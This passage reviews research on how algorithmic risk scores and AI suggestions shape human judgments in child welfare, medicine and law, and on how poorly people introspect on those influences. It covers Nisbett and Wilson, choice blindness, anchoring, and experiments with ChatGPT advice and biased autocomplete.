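The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the others, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. There were only five of them, too few for a precise estimate. The study also had no comparison with images read without a suggestion, so it does not show how often each radiologist would have been correct unaided. Even so, the pattern suggests that a senior clinician who says "I've been doing this for twenty years, I don't need the computer" may still depend on it, though less than her junior colleagues do.

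In all of these studies, the output affected people's beliefs about facts, such as whether a gauge was in the red or whether two prints matched. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) looked for a change in how people use their beliefs to make decisions. They recruited 2,140 members of the public for simulations of two official decisions: whether to detain a defendant before trial, and whether to grant a government loan for home improvements. Both require balancing risk against other concerns, such as the defendant's liberty or the applicant's need.

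The risk assessments improved people's predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk when making decisions. In the pretrial simulation, the same increase in perceived risk had a greater effect on the decisions of participants who saw an assessment. This shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan simulation, the assessments made participants more cautious about risk in general, and the aid they granted fell by 8.3%. These changes offset some of the benefit of better predictions.

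If one of these participants had to explain why she detained a defendant, she would say that he was likely to offend. She might well be right, and the assessment could have made her estimate more accurate. To explain the decision fully, she would also have to say that seeing the assessment made her care more about that risk relative to his liberty. She could discover this only if she remembered how she used to weigh the two, and most people don't keep a record of that. The participants were not judges, and nobody went to jail, so the size of the effect in a courtroom could be quite different. The fear of blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is a reason to expect some effect on officials too.

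### Child-protection workers who kept to their own decisions

Field research gives a more mixed picture than these experiments of how far people in offices follow a computer's suggestions. The best direct observation comes from *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a study of teams in Douglas County, Colorado, that decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. The county randomly gave some of the teams access to a score from 1 to 20, which predicted the chance that authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

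The county filmed the meetings. The researchers obtained usable transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, but only some of the reports went to a team with access to the score. Each team first read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached an initial view. Teams with access to the score looked at it only after this step, and had instructions to factor it into the final decision.

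When a score matched the workers' view, they accepted it. One said that a low score "sounds about right", and the researchers saw nobody question a score that matched the team's view. The workers found mid-range scores useless because they had to decide either to investigate or not. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. When a score differed from the team's view, the workers generally explained it away by saying that it put too much weight on the past or couldn't take account of the details of the new report. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19.

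Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider an injury it could not explain. In the other, the team had decided against a new investigation because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said she no longer felt comfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

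This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, since workers trusted their own judgment and doubted the tool. The evidence is good, and in one respect better than most field research, because the teams stated a view aloud before they saw the score and the tape would have recorded any reversal. The finding therefore doesn't depend entirely on workers' opinions about what influenced them.

A recording would still miss some kinds of influence. If a score that matches the team's view ends the discussion, it has affected how carefully the team considered the case, even though the decision stays the same. The workers had also learned to predict the tool's scores. They made a game of guessing them and expected high ones for families with long histories. A team that expects a high score may take it into account before anyone looks at the screen. Workers once worried that a supervisor might overturn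 their decision "because of the score", a pressure that could also affect people who think the score is wrong.

The Douglas County teams made their own judgment before they saw the score. In Fogliato and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the AI's flags had less effect when participants worked in that order. Officers who see a tool's result when they open the file may therefore not show the same independence.

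Eiermann and colleagues support their reading of the transcripts with a statistical test that found no significant association between scores and decisions. They estimate that each extra point on the scale changed the log odds of an investigation by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to +0.06. Across the 19 points between the lowest and highest scores, that interval would allow the odds of an investigation to fall to about a seventh or to triple. The test is consistent with no influence, but it is too imprecise to rule out a large one. An association would not have proved influence either, since scores and decisions can agree without one affecting the other.

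The workers had received three hours of training on the tool, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records it used. Explaining why the team disagreed with the tool, one worker reasoned that a score was probably low because the family's only history was a charge of driving under the influence. The tool did not use parents' criminal records, so the worker's explanation was sincere but relied on a false belief about the tool.

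### When a comparison of groups finds more than the talk

Randomised trials can measure a score's influence without relying on decision-makers to report it. The Douglas County transcripts come from a larger trial, and Eiermann and colleagues report that workers with access to the score were slightly more likely than those without it to investigate high-risk cases, but no more likely to drop low-risk ones. The small effect fits the transcripts and is in the same direction as the two reversals the researchers heard.

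The effects look larger in two other studies. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and made little difference for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with 4,681 cases in which teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen families. Decisions made with the tool halved the disparities in harm to children by race, sex and income.

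These trials don't contradict the transcripts, because the tools, tasks and staff all differ. Northampton's supervisors had the score with the file, whereas the Douglas County teams looked at it last, which may partly explain the difference. The results also don't show automation bias. If the score directed help to children who needed it and fewer of them came to harm, the officials were probably right to let it influence their decisions. But a parent can't learn from the trial whether the score led to a particular placement.

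Experience seems to matter in the field, as it did for the radiologists. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compares senior staff at a child-abuse hotline, who had made such decisions before the tool arrived, with less experienced colleagues. The newer workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely. They may have deferred to the tool more, or absorbed its way of ranking families, like the visa officer who came to suspect the same applicants as her system. Either way, they have never done the job without the tool, so unlike senior staff they have no earlier practice to compare with.

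Close agreement between score and decision can even arise because the decision-maker influenced the score. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research by Feely, of the University of Connecticut, on risk assessments in child welfare. Some workers manipulated the assessment. Others escalated cases involving families they would probably not have considered at risk on their own clinical judgment. If a worker adjusts an assessment until it supports what she already believes, the score and decision will match perfectly in the record even though the score had no influence. They will also match if she escalates a case because the score is high. She can tell which happened more easily than any auditor can, but she may have good reason not to say.

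Interviews are useful for learning about a workaround, a rule people resent or a supervisor they fear. They are less reliable when people say that they seldom defer to a tool. A professional who says so is probably stating an honest policy, and may well keep to it, as most of the Douglas County workers seem to have done. The pilots who said that they would never shut down an engine on an alert alone were also being honest, but nothing in the interview distinguished them from pilots who would have kept to that policy. Their failure to keep to it emerged only when they faced a false alert in a simulator.

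## How well people know the causes of their own judgments

The pilots who wrongly described how they would respond to an engine alert made a kind of mistake that psychologists have studied since the 1970s, mostly in settings without machines. An *introspective report* is a person's own statement of what caused their judgment. People seem to have an advantage over others in explaining their own judgments because only they experience their own thinking, but psychologists disagree about how large that advantage is.

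### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the pessimistic case by reviewing earlier experiments and adding several of their own. They distinguished the contents of thought from the process that produces them. People know a great deal about the contents, such as what they are attending to, how they feel and what they plan to do, but they often know much less about the process. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name can produce it at once but can't say how they found it. One acquaintance of theirs insisted that he could, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname. But that was an intermediate result, and it didn't explain how he had retrieved his uncle's name.

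People are often wrong about what influenced them, even when they are fully aware of both the thing that influenced them and their response to it. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

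People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another of their studies, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

The last premise is that outsiders make the same mistakes. If people could observe their own mental processes, they should explain their judgments more accurately than someone who has only heard the situation described. Nisbett and Wilson found that the two groups usually gave similar explanations. They concluded that people explain a judgment by inferring what would plausibly cause it, then report the answer as something they observed. The report is correct whenever the plausible cause is also the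 real one.

### The applicant who spilled her coffee

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the claim that people should be accurate about plausible causes of their judgments and inaccurate about implausible ones. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether readers expected to meet her or a different applicant.

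The readers rated how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients, how intelligent she was and how flexible she would be. They then stated how each factor had influenced each rating. Separate observers, who never saw a file, estimated how such factors would affect their own ratings. The experimenters calculated each factor's actual effect by comparing the average ratings from readers whose files contained it with those from readers whose files did not.

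| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers accurately reported what affected their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials ought to count. The observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings, readers' reports had almost no relation to the actual effects but still resembled the observers' guesses.

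The agreement about intelligence proves little by itself, because readers with perfect insight and observers with a good theory would both be right and so would agree. The shared errors are better evidence, because readers who could observe their own thinking should not make the same mistakes as people who had never seen the file.

Nisbett and Wilson argued from this result that people show awareness of an influence only if they describe it more accurately than an observer could. By this standard, an officer who correctly says that a high risk score made her more cautious has not yet shown self-knowledge, because any colleague would have guessed the same.

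The experiment provides weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. There were only five factors, so each correlation compares five averages with five others. The usual 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so nobody knows how much the coffee affected any particular reader. A reader may have described her own reaction correctly even if it differed from the average. Critics who reanalysed the data objected to the statistical tests and found clear evidence that readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

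Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, since they had not interrupted participants during a judgment or coached them to watch for its causes.

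### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Such experiments compare groups, so they can show that reports are wrong on average but can't identify which individual reports are wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph to look at again while explaining the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

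Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 switched rounds, or 13%. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Making the two faces less alike did not help people detect the switch, but giving them unlimited time to choose helped somewhat.

Most participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had not chosen. Some who had chosen a blonde woman were shown a dark-haired one and said they liked her dark hair. This is *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of the reasons for one's own choice. Others gave the reason for their original choice, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of the unsmiling woman. Raters who did not know which pictures had been switched found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones.

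Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. When the Lund researchers later repeated the trick with jams and teas, participants detected no more than a third of the switches. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call the effect choice blindness and present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say had been cited constantly but had produced no research programme.

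A fluent, detailed and confident explanation is poor evidence that its reasons caused the choice, since people who were tricked gave equally good explanations for choices they had never made. The trick does not show that explanations of real choices are usually false, and people may keep better track of a decision to refuse a visa than of a trivial preference between two strangers' faces.

### Experts and numbers that should not matter

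Professionals may also misjudge what influences them, even within their own field. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked students and estate agents to tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information, except that the listing price varied. Both groups gave higher values when the listing price was higher. The agents were less likely than the students to acknowledge this influence, and few named the listing price among their main considerations.

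A listing price contains some information about a house, so an agent could reasonably give it some weight. The agents' mistake was to believe that they had given it almost none. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment with agents and students, measured this effect with an *anchoring index*, which is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the starting numbers they saw. The index is 0% if the starting numbers have no effect and 100% if the estimates differ by as much as the starting numbers do. The agents' index was 67%.

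Judges are also susceptible to anchoring, even by numbers that contain no information. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges read about a crime and considered a prosecutor's sentencing demand. The judges knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Those who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months. The anchoring index, which is the difference in sentences divided by the 22-month difference in demands, is therefore about 36%.

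In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the same three psychologists told experienced legal professionals in one study that the sentencing demand was random, and in another had them produce it themselves by throwing dice. The professionals' sentences still moved toward the demand, and neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect.

These were hypothetical cases, and real courts provide arguments from both sides. An analysis quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* found that anchoring was somewhat weaker in criminal than in civil proceedings, and that a counter-demand from the defence did not substantially reduce the effect of the first number. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, a more precise price has a stronger effect on amateurs, but a very precise one can backfire with experts,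 as when a seller asks estate agents for €978,781.63.

The sentencing experiments measured how the number influenced the lawyers, not what the lawyers knew about that influence. Either they did not know that the number had affected them, or they knew and could not undo the effect. In both cases, no judge would cite a throw of the dice to defend a sentence, so the reasons the lawyers might give, such as the harm to the victim or the defendant's record, would omit something that had helped determine the sentence's length.

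### Comparing stated weights with actual ones

All of these experiments test a single influence. *Policy capturing* looks at how a person combines many. A researcher collects a judge's ratings of a large number of cases and uses regression, a statistical method for finding how an outcome varies with several factors, to recover the weight the judge gives to each. For a visa officer who rates how likely applicants are to leave on time, the equation might be:

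rating = b₀ + b₁ × bank balance + b₂ × travel history + b₃ × employment + error

If the researcher puts the factors on a common scale, the sizes of b₁, b₂ and b₃ show the factors' relative importance. Suppose they are 4, 12 and 4. The officer then gives 20% of the weight to the bank balance, 60% to travel history and 20% to employment. If she says she gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, she greatly overestimates how much the bank balance matters to her.

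In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such comparisons, mostly of clinical psychologists making diagnoses or stockbrokers assessing shares. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the review found serious discrepancies between the weights people reported and the weights inferred from their judgments in every study that allowed a comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all of the studies found *some* correspondence, since they had seen so little accuracy elsewhere. They suspected that the professionals were remembering their training. A clinician learns that a high score on a schizophrenia scale indicates serious illness, and could state that rule before seeing any patients. To test this, they proposed asking professionals for their weights in advance, or asking what weights a typical colleague uses, and checking whether their reports about their own judgments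 were more accurate than those answers.

The discrepancies don't always mean that officers lack self-knowledge. Applicants with more money also tend to travel more, and when two factors rise and fall together, regression cannot reliably separate their effects. Researchers can invent cases in which the factors vary independently, though some of these will look odd to a professional. The equation above may also be too simple. For example, it can't represent an officer who reads the employer's letter carefully only when the bank balance is low. Few people ever have to assign percentages to their reasons, so an officer may understand her priorities and still state them badly as numbers.

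Around 1990, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty avoided this last problem by asking people to recognise their weights instead of stating them. They showed participants the recovered weights of several people, including their own, and many could pick out their own set. A general theory of how people make such judgments would not have helped, because everyone relying on it would have picked the same set. The participants evidently knew something about themselves in particular, which comes close to meeting Nisbett and Wilson's stricter definition. But they recognised a pattern across many cases, and an officer who can recognise her usual priorities may still not know what determined her decision on a particular file.

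### What it takes to correct an influence

Someone who can't report an influence precisely might still be able to remove it, but only under conditions that Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out in 1994. They called the problem *mental contamination*, in which a person reaches an unwanted judgment because of unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. To remove the influence, the person must notice it, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the judgment.

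The instruction that Canadian visa officers receive about triage results mainly gives them a reason to correct for the results' influence. Officers cannot learn from it how much a result has influenced their judgment on a particular file.

Wilson and Brekke also reviewed what happens when researchers warn people about an influence (quoted in Econlib, 2010). Some warnings removed the influence, some changed nothing, and others led people to correct too little or too much. One example of overcorrection comes from studies of *priming*, in which recently thinking about an idea such as kindness makes people see more kindness in a stranger. When people realised that an arbitrary event had put the idea in their minds, they often judged the stranger to be less kind than they otherwise would have. Laboratories that later repeated some classic priming studies found little or no effect, so these results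 are shaky, but the difficulty of correcting by the right amount does not depend on priming.

Suppose an officer sees a risk score of 60% and estimates an applicant's risk at 35%. She suspects that the score raised her estimate by 5 points, so she lowers it to 30%. She will feel equally conscientious whether this correction is too small or too large. If she would have said 20% without the score, she has corrected only a third of its effect. If she would have said 33%, she has overcorrected, and the applicant benefits from her distrust of the system.

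An unpublished experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe suggests that people are poor at judging how strongly information influences their judgments. Sixty students estimated how an average student would behave in several psychology experiments. Some first learned how one randomly chosen student had behaved. This information strongly affected their estimates for some experiments and had no effect for others, but these students reported relying on it moderately every time.

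People could work out how much something influenced them if they remembered what they thought before it, but that memory can change too. George Goethals and Richard Reckman, whose study Nisbett and Wilson also recount, recorded high-school students' opinions on school busing for racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject in groups. Each group included a persuasive student, secretly working for the researchers, who argued against the group's view. Most students who had favoured busing came out opposed to it. When asked to recall their original opinions, knowing that the researchers would check, they remembered, on average, having been against busing all along. None reported that the discussion had changed their position.

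An officer could similarly form a favourable first impression of an applicant, see a high-risk label and remember having had doubts from the start. She would sincerely report that the label only confirmed what she already thought.

People also tend to think that biases affect others more than themselves, which Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described in 2002 as the *bias blind spot*. One explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, and when they notice no bias in themselves, they conclude that they have none.

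Nisbett and Wilson had seen this reaction years earlier. In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, some people took a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling. They then tolerated electric shocks with four times the amperage that others accepted, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of 12 said they had made this connection. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically replied that many people probably did think that way, but they themselves had not.

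### The case for introspection

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made the best-known defence of introspective reports in the 1980s, arguing that a report's accuracy depends on what the person was attending to and when the researcher asks. People who think aloud while working on a problem can say what they are attending to, and this need not change how they solve it. If a researcher waits until afterwards and asks why, the person may have forgotten the relevant thoughts, or may never have had any that answer the question. They then have to infer an answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson claimed.

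On this view, researchers in the classic experiments asked participants about something they could not have observed. To know whether position affected the choice of stockings, a shopper would have needed to know how choices would differ if the stockings were rearranged, but each shopper saw only one arrangement. This does not mean that shoppers knew nothing about their own thinking. A shopper who had talked while choosing might have said that she was working along the table and that the last pair felt slightly smoother.

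The defence covers some influences on officers better than others. An officer who thinks aloud might say, "That's a high score, I'd better look at the bank statement." A recording of this would be good evidence that the score directed her attention, but it would contain nothing about a document she never considered opening.

In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks challenged claims of unconscious influence more broadly, arguing that researchers had often tested awareness badly and accepted striking results too readily. In their view, a fair test should be sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. Researchers should also ask people about the information that actually drove their choice, and do so soon after the decision, before they forget. Otherwise, a person may seem unaware of an influence only because the question came too late or was about the wrong information.

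In the stockings experiment, shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and compared each with the best so far. If they preferred the newer pair whenever two seemed equal, they would usually have chosen the last one. Position would then have affected the choice only by determining the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said she chose the pair that seemed best would have correctly reported the immediate cause of her choice.

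Newell and Shanks's argument is a good defense of the shopper, but it is less help to someone who needs to know whether an output changed a decision. An officer who cites a suspicious deposit can use the argument to answer the charge that she invented her reason, but she can't use it to find out whether a label made the deposit look suspicious.

The most encouraging evidence comes from choices between options with several attributes, such as homes that differ in rent, size and distance from work. In recent experiments based on policy capturing, Adam Morris and colleagues inferred from a series of choices how much weight each person gave to each attribute, then compared this with what the person said. The reports were fairly accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have little or no access to how they choose, and it suggests that some earlier failures came from the tasks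 and questions researchers used.

Such tasks also make introspection easier than casework does. The attributes are few and clearly displayed, and people expect all of them to matter. Participants make many similar choices in a row, so they have a chance to notice their own habits. An officer who deliberately weighed a risk score as one attribute among others could report its influence just as accurately. That influence would be harder to report if the score changed how she saw the other attributes.

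### Which influences people can report

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their judgments accurately when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and few other plausible causes could be confused with it. Their critics would expect accuracy in much the same cases, but would call the ability behind it genuine insight. An officer can therefore usually be believed when she says that a missing document decided a case, or that she deliberately followed a recommendation she did not understand.

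Nisbett and Wilson also listed the kinds of influence they expected people to be worst at reporting. One is the *mechanics of judgment*, such as starting numbers and the order in which people see things. These seem too trivial to affect a serious decision, so people don't think of them when looking for a cause. A risk score that an officer reads before opening the file is both a starting number and the first thing she sees.

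Context can also make it hard for people to identify what caused a judgment. When someone asks an officer why she doubted a bank statement, the question directs her attention to the statement and away from the system's label beside it. If the questioner mentions the label, she may instead credit it with an influence it didn't have. Nisbett and Wilson showed people a film while a power saw ran outside the room. The noise had no detectable effect on the viewers' ratings of the film, but 55% of them later said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. An officer who has to fill in a box about the system's role may likewise report an influence because the form has made one seem plausible.

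People also rarely mention things that did not happen. A file that arrives without a warning can reassure an officer, but she is unlikely to give the lack of a warning as a reason for approving it. She will probably mention something in the file, such as the applicant's steady job.

All these reports probably become less accurate with time. People forget minor influences and may assume that the decision had the usual causes. An applicant may ask for an explanation months after the refusal, when the officer has handled thousands of other files.

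An officer's confidence does not show whether she is reporting the actual cause of her decision or only a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people feel certain about a cause when it is memorable and plausible and few other causes come to mind, whether or not it had any effect. An officer who refused an applicant with an obviously weak bank statement will be very sure that the statement was the reason, and she would be just as sure if the system's score had made the difference.

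## Experiments that compare an AI's influence with what people say about it

Since 2022, researchers have begun to test people's accounts of AI influence much as Nisbett and Wilson tested accounts of stockings and job files. They vary what an AI tells people, measure how much their judgments change, and ask them what part the AI played. The results depend partly on the question asked, because a person may be able to say which source felt influential but not know what she would have decided if she had never seen it.

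### Judgments people imagine making without the advice

In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without ChatGPT's advice. In December 2022, the participants, who were US residents, read about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In one version, someone could switch it to a track where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Participants had to say whether sacrificing one life to save five was right.

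Participants first read an answer to that question from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had given answers for and against the sacrifice on different occasions, so the researchers could randomly assign each participant a real answer from one side or the other. They told some participants that the answer came from a chatbot and others that it came from a moral adviser.

In both dilemmas, people who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference.

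The researchers then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. Many of them could be right, since plenty of people already have a view on killing one person to save five. But their answers can also be used to work out what each participant claimed they would have judged without the advice. Someone who approved of the sacrifice and said they would have made the same judgment counts as approving, and someone who approved but said they would have judged otherwise counts as disapproving. Because the advice was random, these claimed judgments should have been about the same in both groups if participants had judged its influence correctly. Instead, they leaned towards whichever advice people had read, in both dilemmas and whoever the supposed adviser was.

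Suppose that half of all people would approve of the sacrifice without advice, and that the advice moves 20 in every 100 people towards approving. Suppose also that one in five people on each side says they would have judged differently without the advice.

| Advice read by 100 people | Approve unaided | Approve after advice | Approve in their imagined judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the sacrifice | 50 | 70 | 62 |
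| Against the sacrifice | 50 | 30 | 38 |

In each group, 20 people changed their minds and 20 people say the advice changed their judgment, so the total is right. But some of those who report a change didn't change their minds, and the imagined judgments still differ by 24 percentage points between the groups when the true difference is zero. This gap is smaller than the 40-point gap between the actual judgments even though the people in the example answered without any insight, so the smaller gap isn't evidence of insight.

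An officer who tries to imagine a file without its risk score may still feel the suspicion the score gave her. She will then conclude that she would have refused the applicant anyway, and she will be wrong in the cases where the score changed her decision.

The trolley experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how far either kind of advice moved people from their unaided judgment. Krügel and colleagues also analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. Excluding people after they have read the advice can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. It also means that the people who misjudged the influence of the advice had paid attention to the advice and remembered it.

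While 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, only 67% said so of the other participants. This fits the bias blind spot, and 79% also considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### Opinions that shift as people write

Participants in the trolley experiment knew they were reading advice, but people may not see a writing assistant's offer to finish a sentence as advice. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early test in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as those who wrote without AI, and they were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

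Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that test, ran two more experiments and published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, according to their preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs.

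In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had no help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from an AI model instructed to favour testing, and could press the tab key to accept them. A third group instead read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who had no help. The suggestions also had more effect than the list, so new information can't fully explain the shift. Attitudes moved even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested text.

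The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with biased suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, and the control group did not.

The researchers asked users whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and whether the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Most said the suggestions were balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Those who called the suggestions balanced were wrong, because the researchers had built the assistant to take one side. It is harder to tell whether any individual user was wrong to deny being influenced. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a quarter of the users moved two points and the rest didn't move.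 In the second case, most of the people who denied being influenced would be right.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers: "We told people before, and after, to be careful." A writer cannot learn from a general warning which of her sentences would have been different without the suggestions.

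Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify what caused the shift. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments easier to recall. Any of these could affect an officer who uses a tool that drafts her case notes. If the draft calls an applicant's travel plans "vague" and she leaves the word in, she may later treat it as her own assessment.

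### Picking out the more influential source

People do better when they can compare sources. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants saw a description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order. At each stage, they used five-point scales to rate how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

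Wang and colleagues measured a source's influence as the change in a person's rating immediately after that person saw the source, counted as positive if the rating moved in the direction the source suggested. On average, the AI summary moved people's feelings about a product 0.64 points towards its verdict. In the study's statistical model, the movement was about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. A negative summary shown first had the largest effect, about 1.5 points, perhaps partly because an attractive product description leaves more room to move down than up.

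Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide. Researchers compared these rankings with the measured changes. In about two-thirds of cases (67.4% for intention to buy and 66.2% for feelings about the product), participants ranked the summary and the reviews in the order of their measured influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%.

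A two-thirds success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the reviews were usually the stronger influence and people usually ranked them first. Wang and colleagues estimate that the summary was stronger in about 27–28% of cases. If that is right, someone who always named the reviews, without thinking about their own reactions, would have made fewer mistakes than the participants did.

The correlations between how highly people ranked a source and how much it had influenced them are better evidence of awareness. They were between 0.22 and 0.25 in size for both summaries and reviews, so people had a weak sense of what had affected them on a particular product.

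Helpfulness is also an imperfect measure of influence. A shopper may reasonably find four reviews very helpful because they confirm a rating she has already given, yet their measured influence would be zero. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore arise because participants were asked about helpfulness rather than influence. The researchers also had not planned the rankings in advance, so this part of the study was exploratory. Still, the lopsided pattern fits what participants wrote. One explained, "I listen to people over AI." That participant may have stated a real preference without accurately describing what had changed the ratings.

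The order in which people saw the sources matters for offices that put a summary at the top of the file. If an officer reads the summary first, she has no rating from before she saw it, and the documents may only confirm a view that the summary gave her. She may still believe that the documents decided the case, because she gives them more weight in principle.

### Noticing an influence and moving anyway

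In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants reported more influence from the AI in the conditions where it influenced them more. The researchers asked 240 people with stock-market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, whatever the participant thought. Afterwards, participants could rank the companies again. The facts supported several reasonable rankings, so a participant who moved towards the AI's ranking was not necessarily making a mistake.

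For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to details of their lives, such as their occupation, income and values. It used the same evidence and argued for its assigned ranking in the same way with everyone. Of the participants who had personalised conversations, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The personalised group also moved closer to the AI's ranking.

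Participants then rated how much they agreed that the AI had influenced their final decision, that it had affected their ranking, and that they had considered it when deciding. The average was 5.20 out of 7 with personalised arguments and 4.46 without. The group whose decisions changed more therefore also reported more influence, but it did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, more intelligent or more likely to be right.

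Reported influence matched actual influence less closely in other comparisons. People who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards it, with a correlation of 0.40 between initial disagreement and movement. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because someone who already agrees with the AI cannot move closer to it. But the correlation between initial disagreement and *reported* influence was only 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People who initially disagreed more also thought the AI's advice was less correct, even though they moved towards it.

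These participants had an advantage that most officers lack. They had recorded a ranking before they spoke to the AI, and the screen showed it beside the AI's ranking during the conversation. Someone who sees that she first ranked Company B highest and now prefers the AI's choice, Company A, can infer that the AI probably influenced her. She needs no special access to her own thinking, since an observer could infer the same from the two rankings. An officer who sees a score when she opens the file has no earlier decision to compare with her final one.

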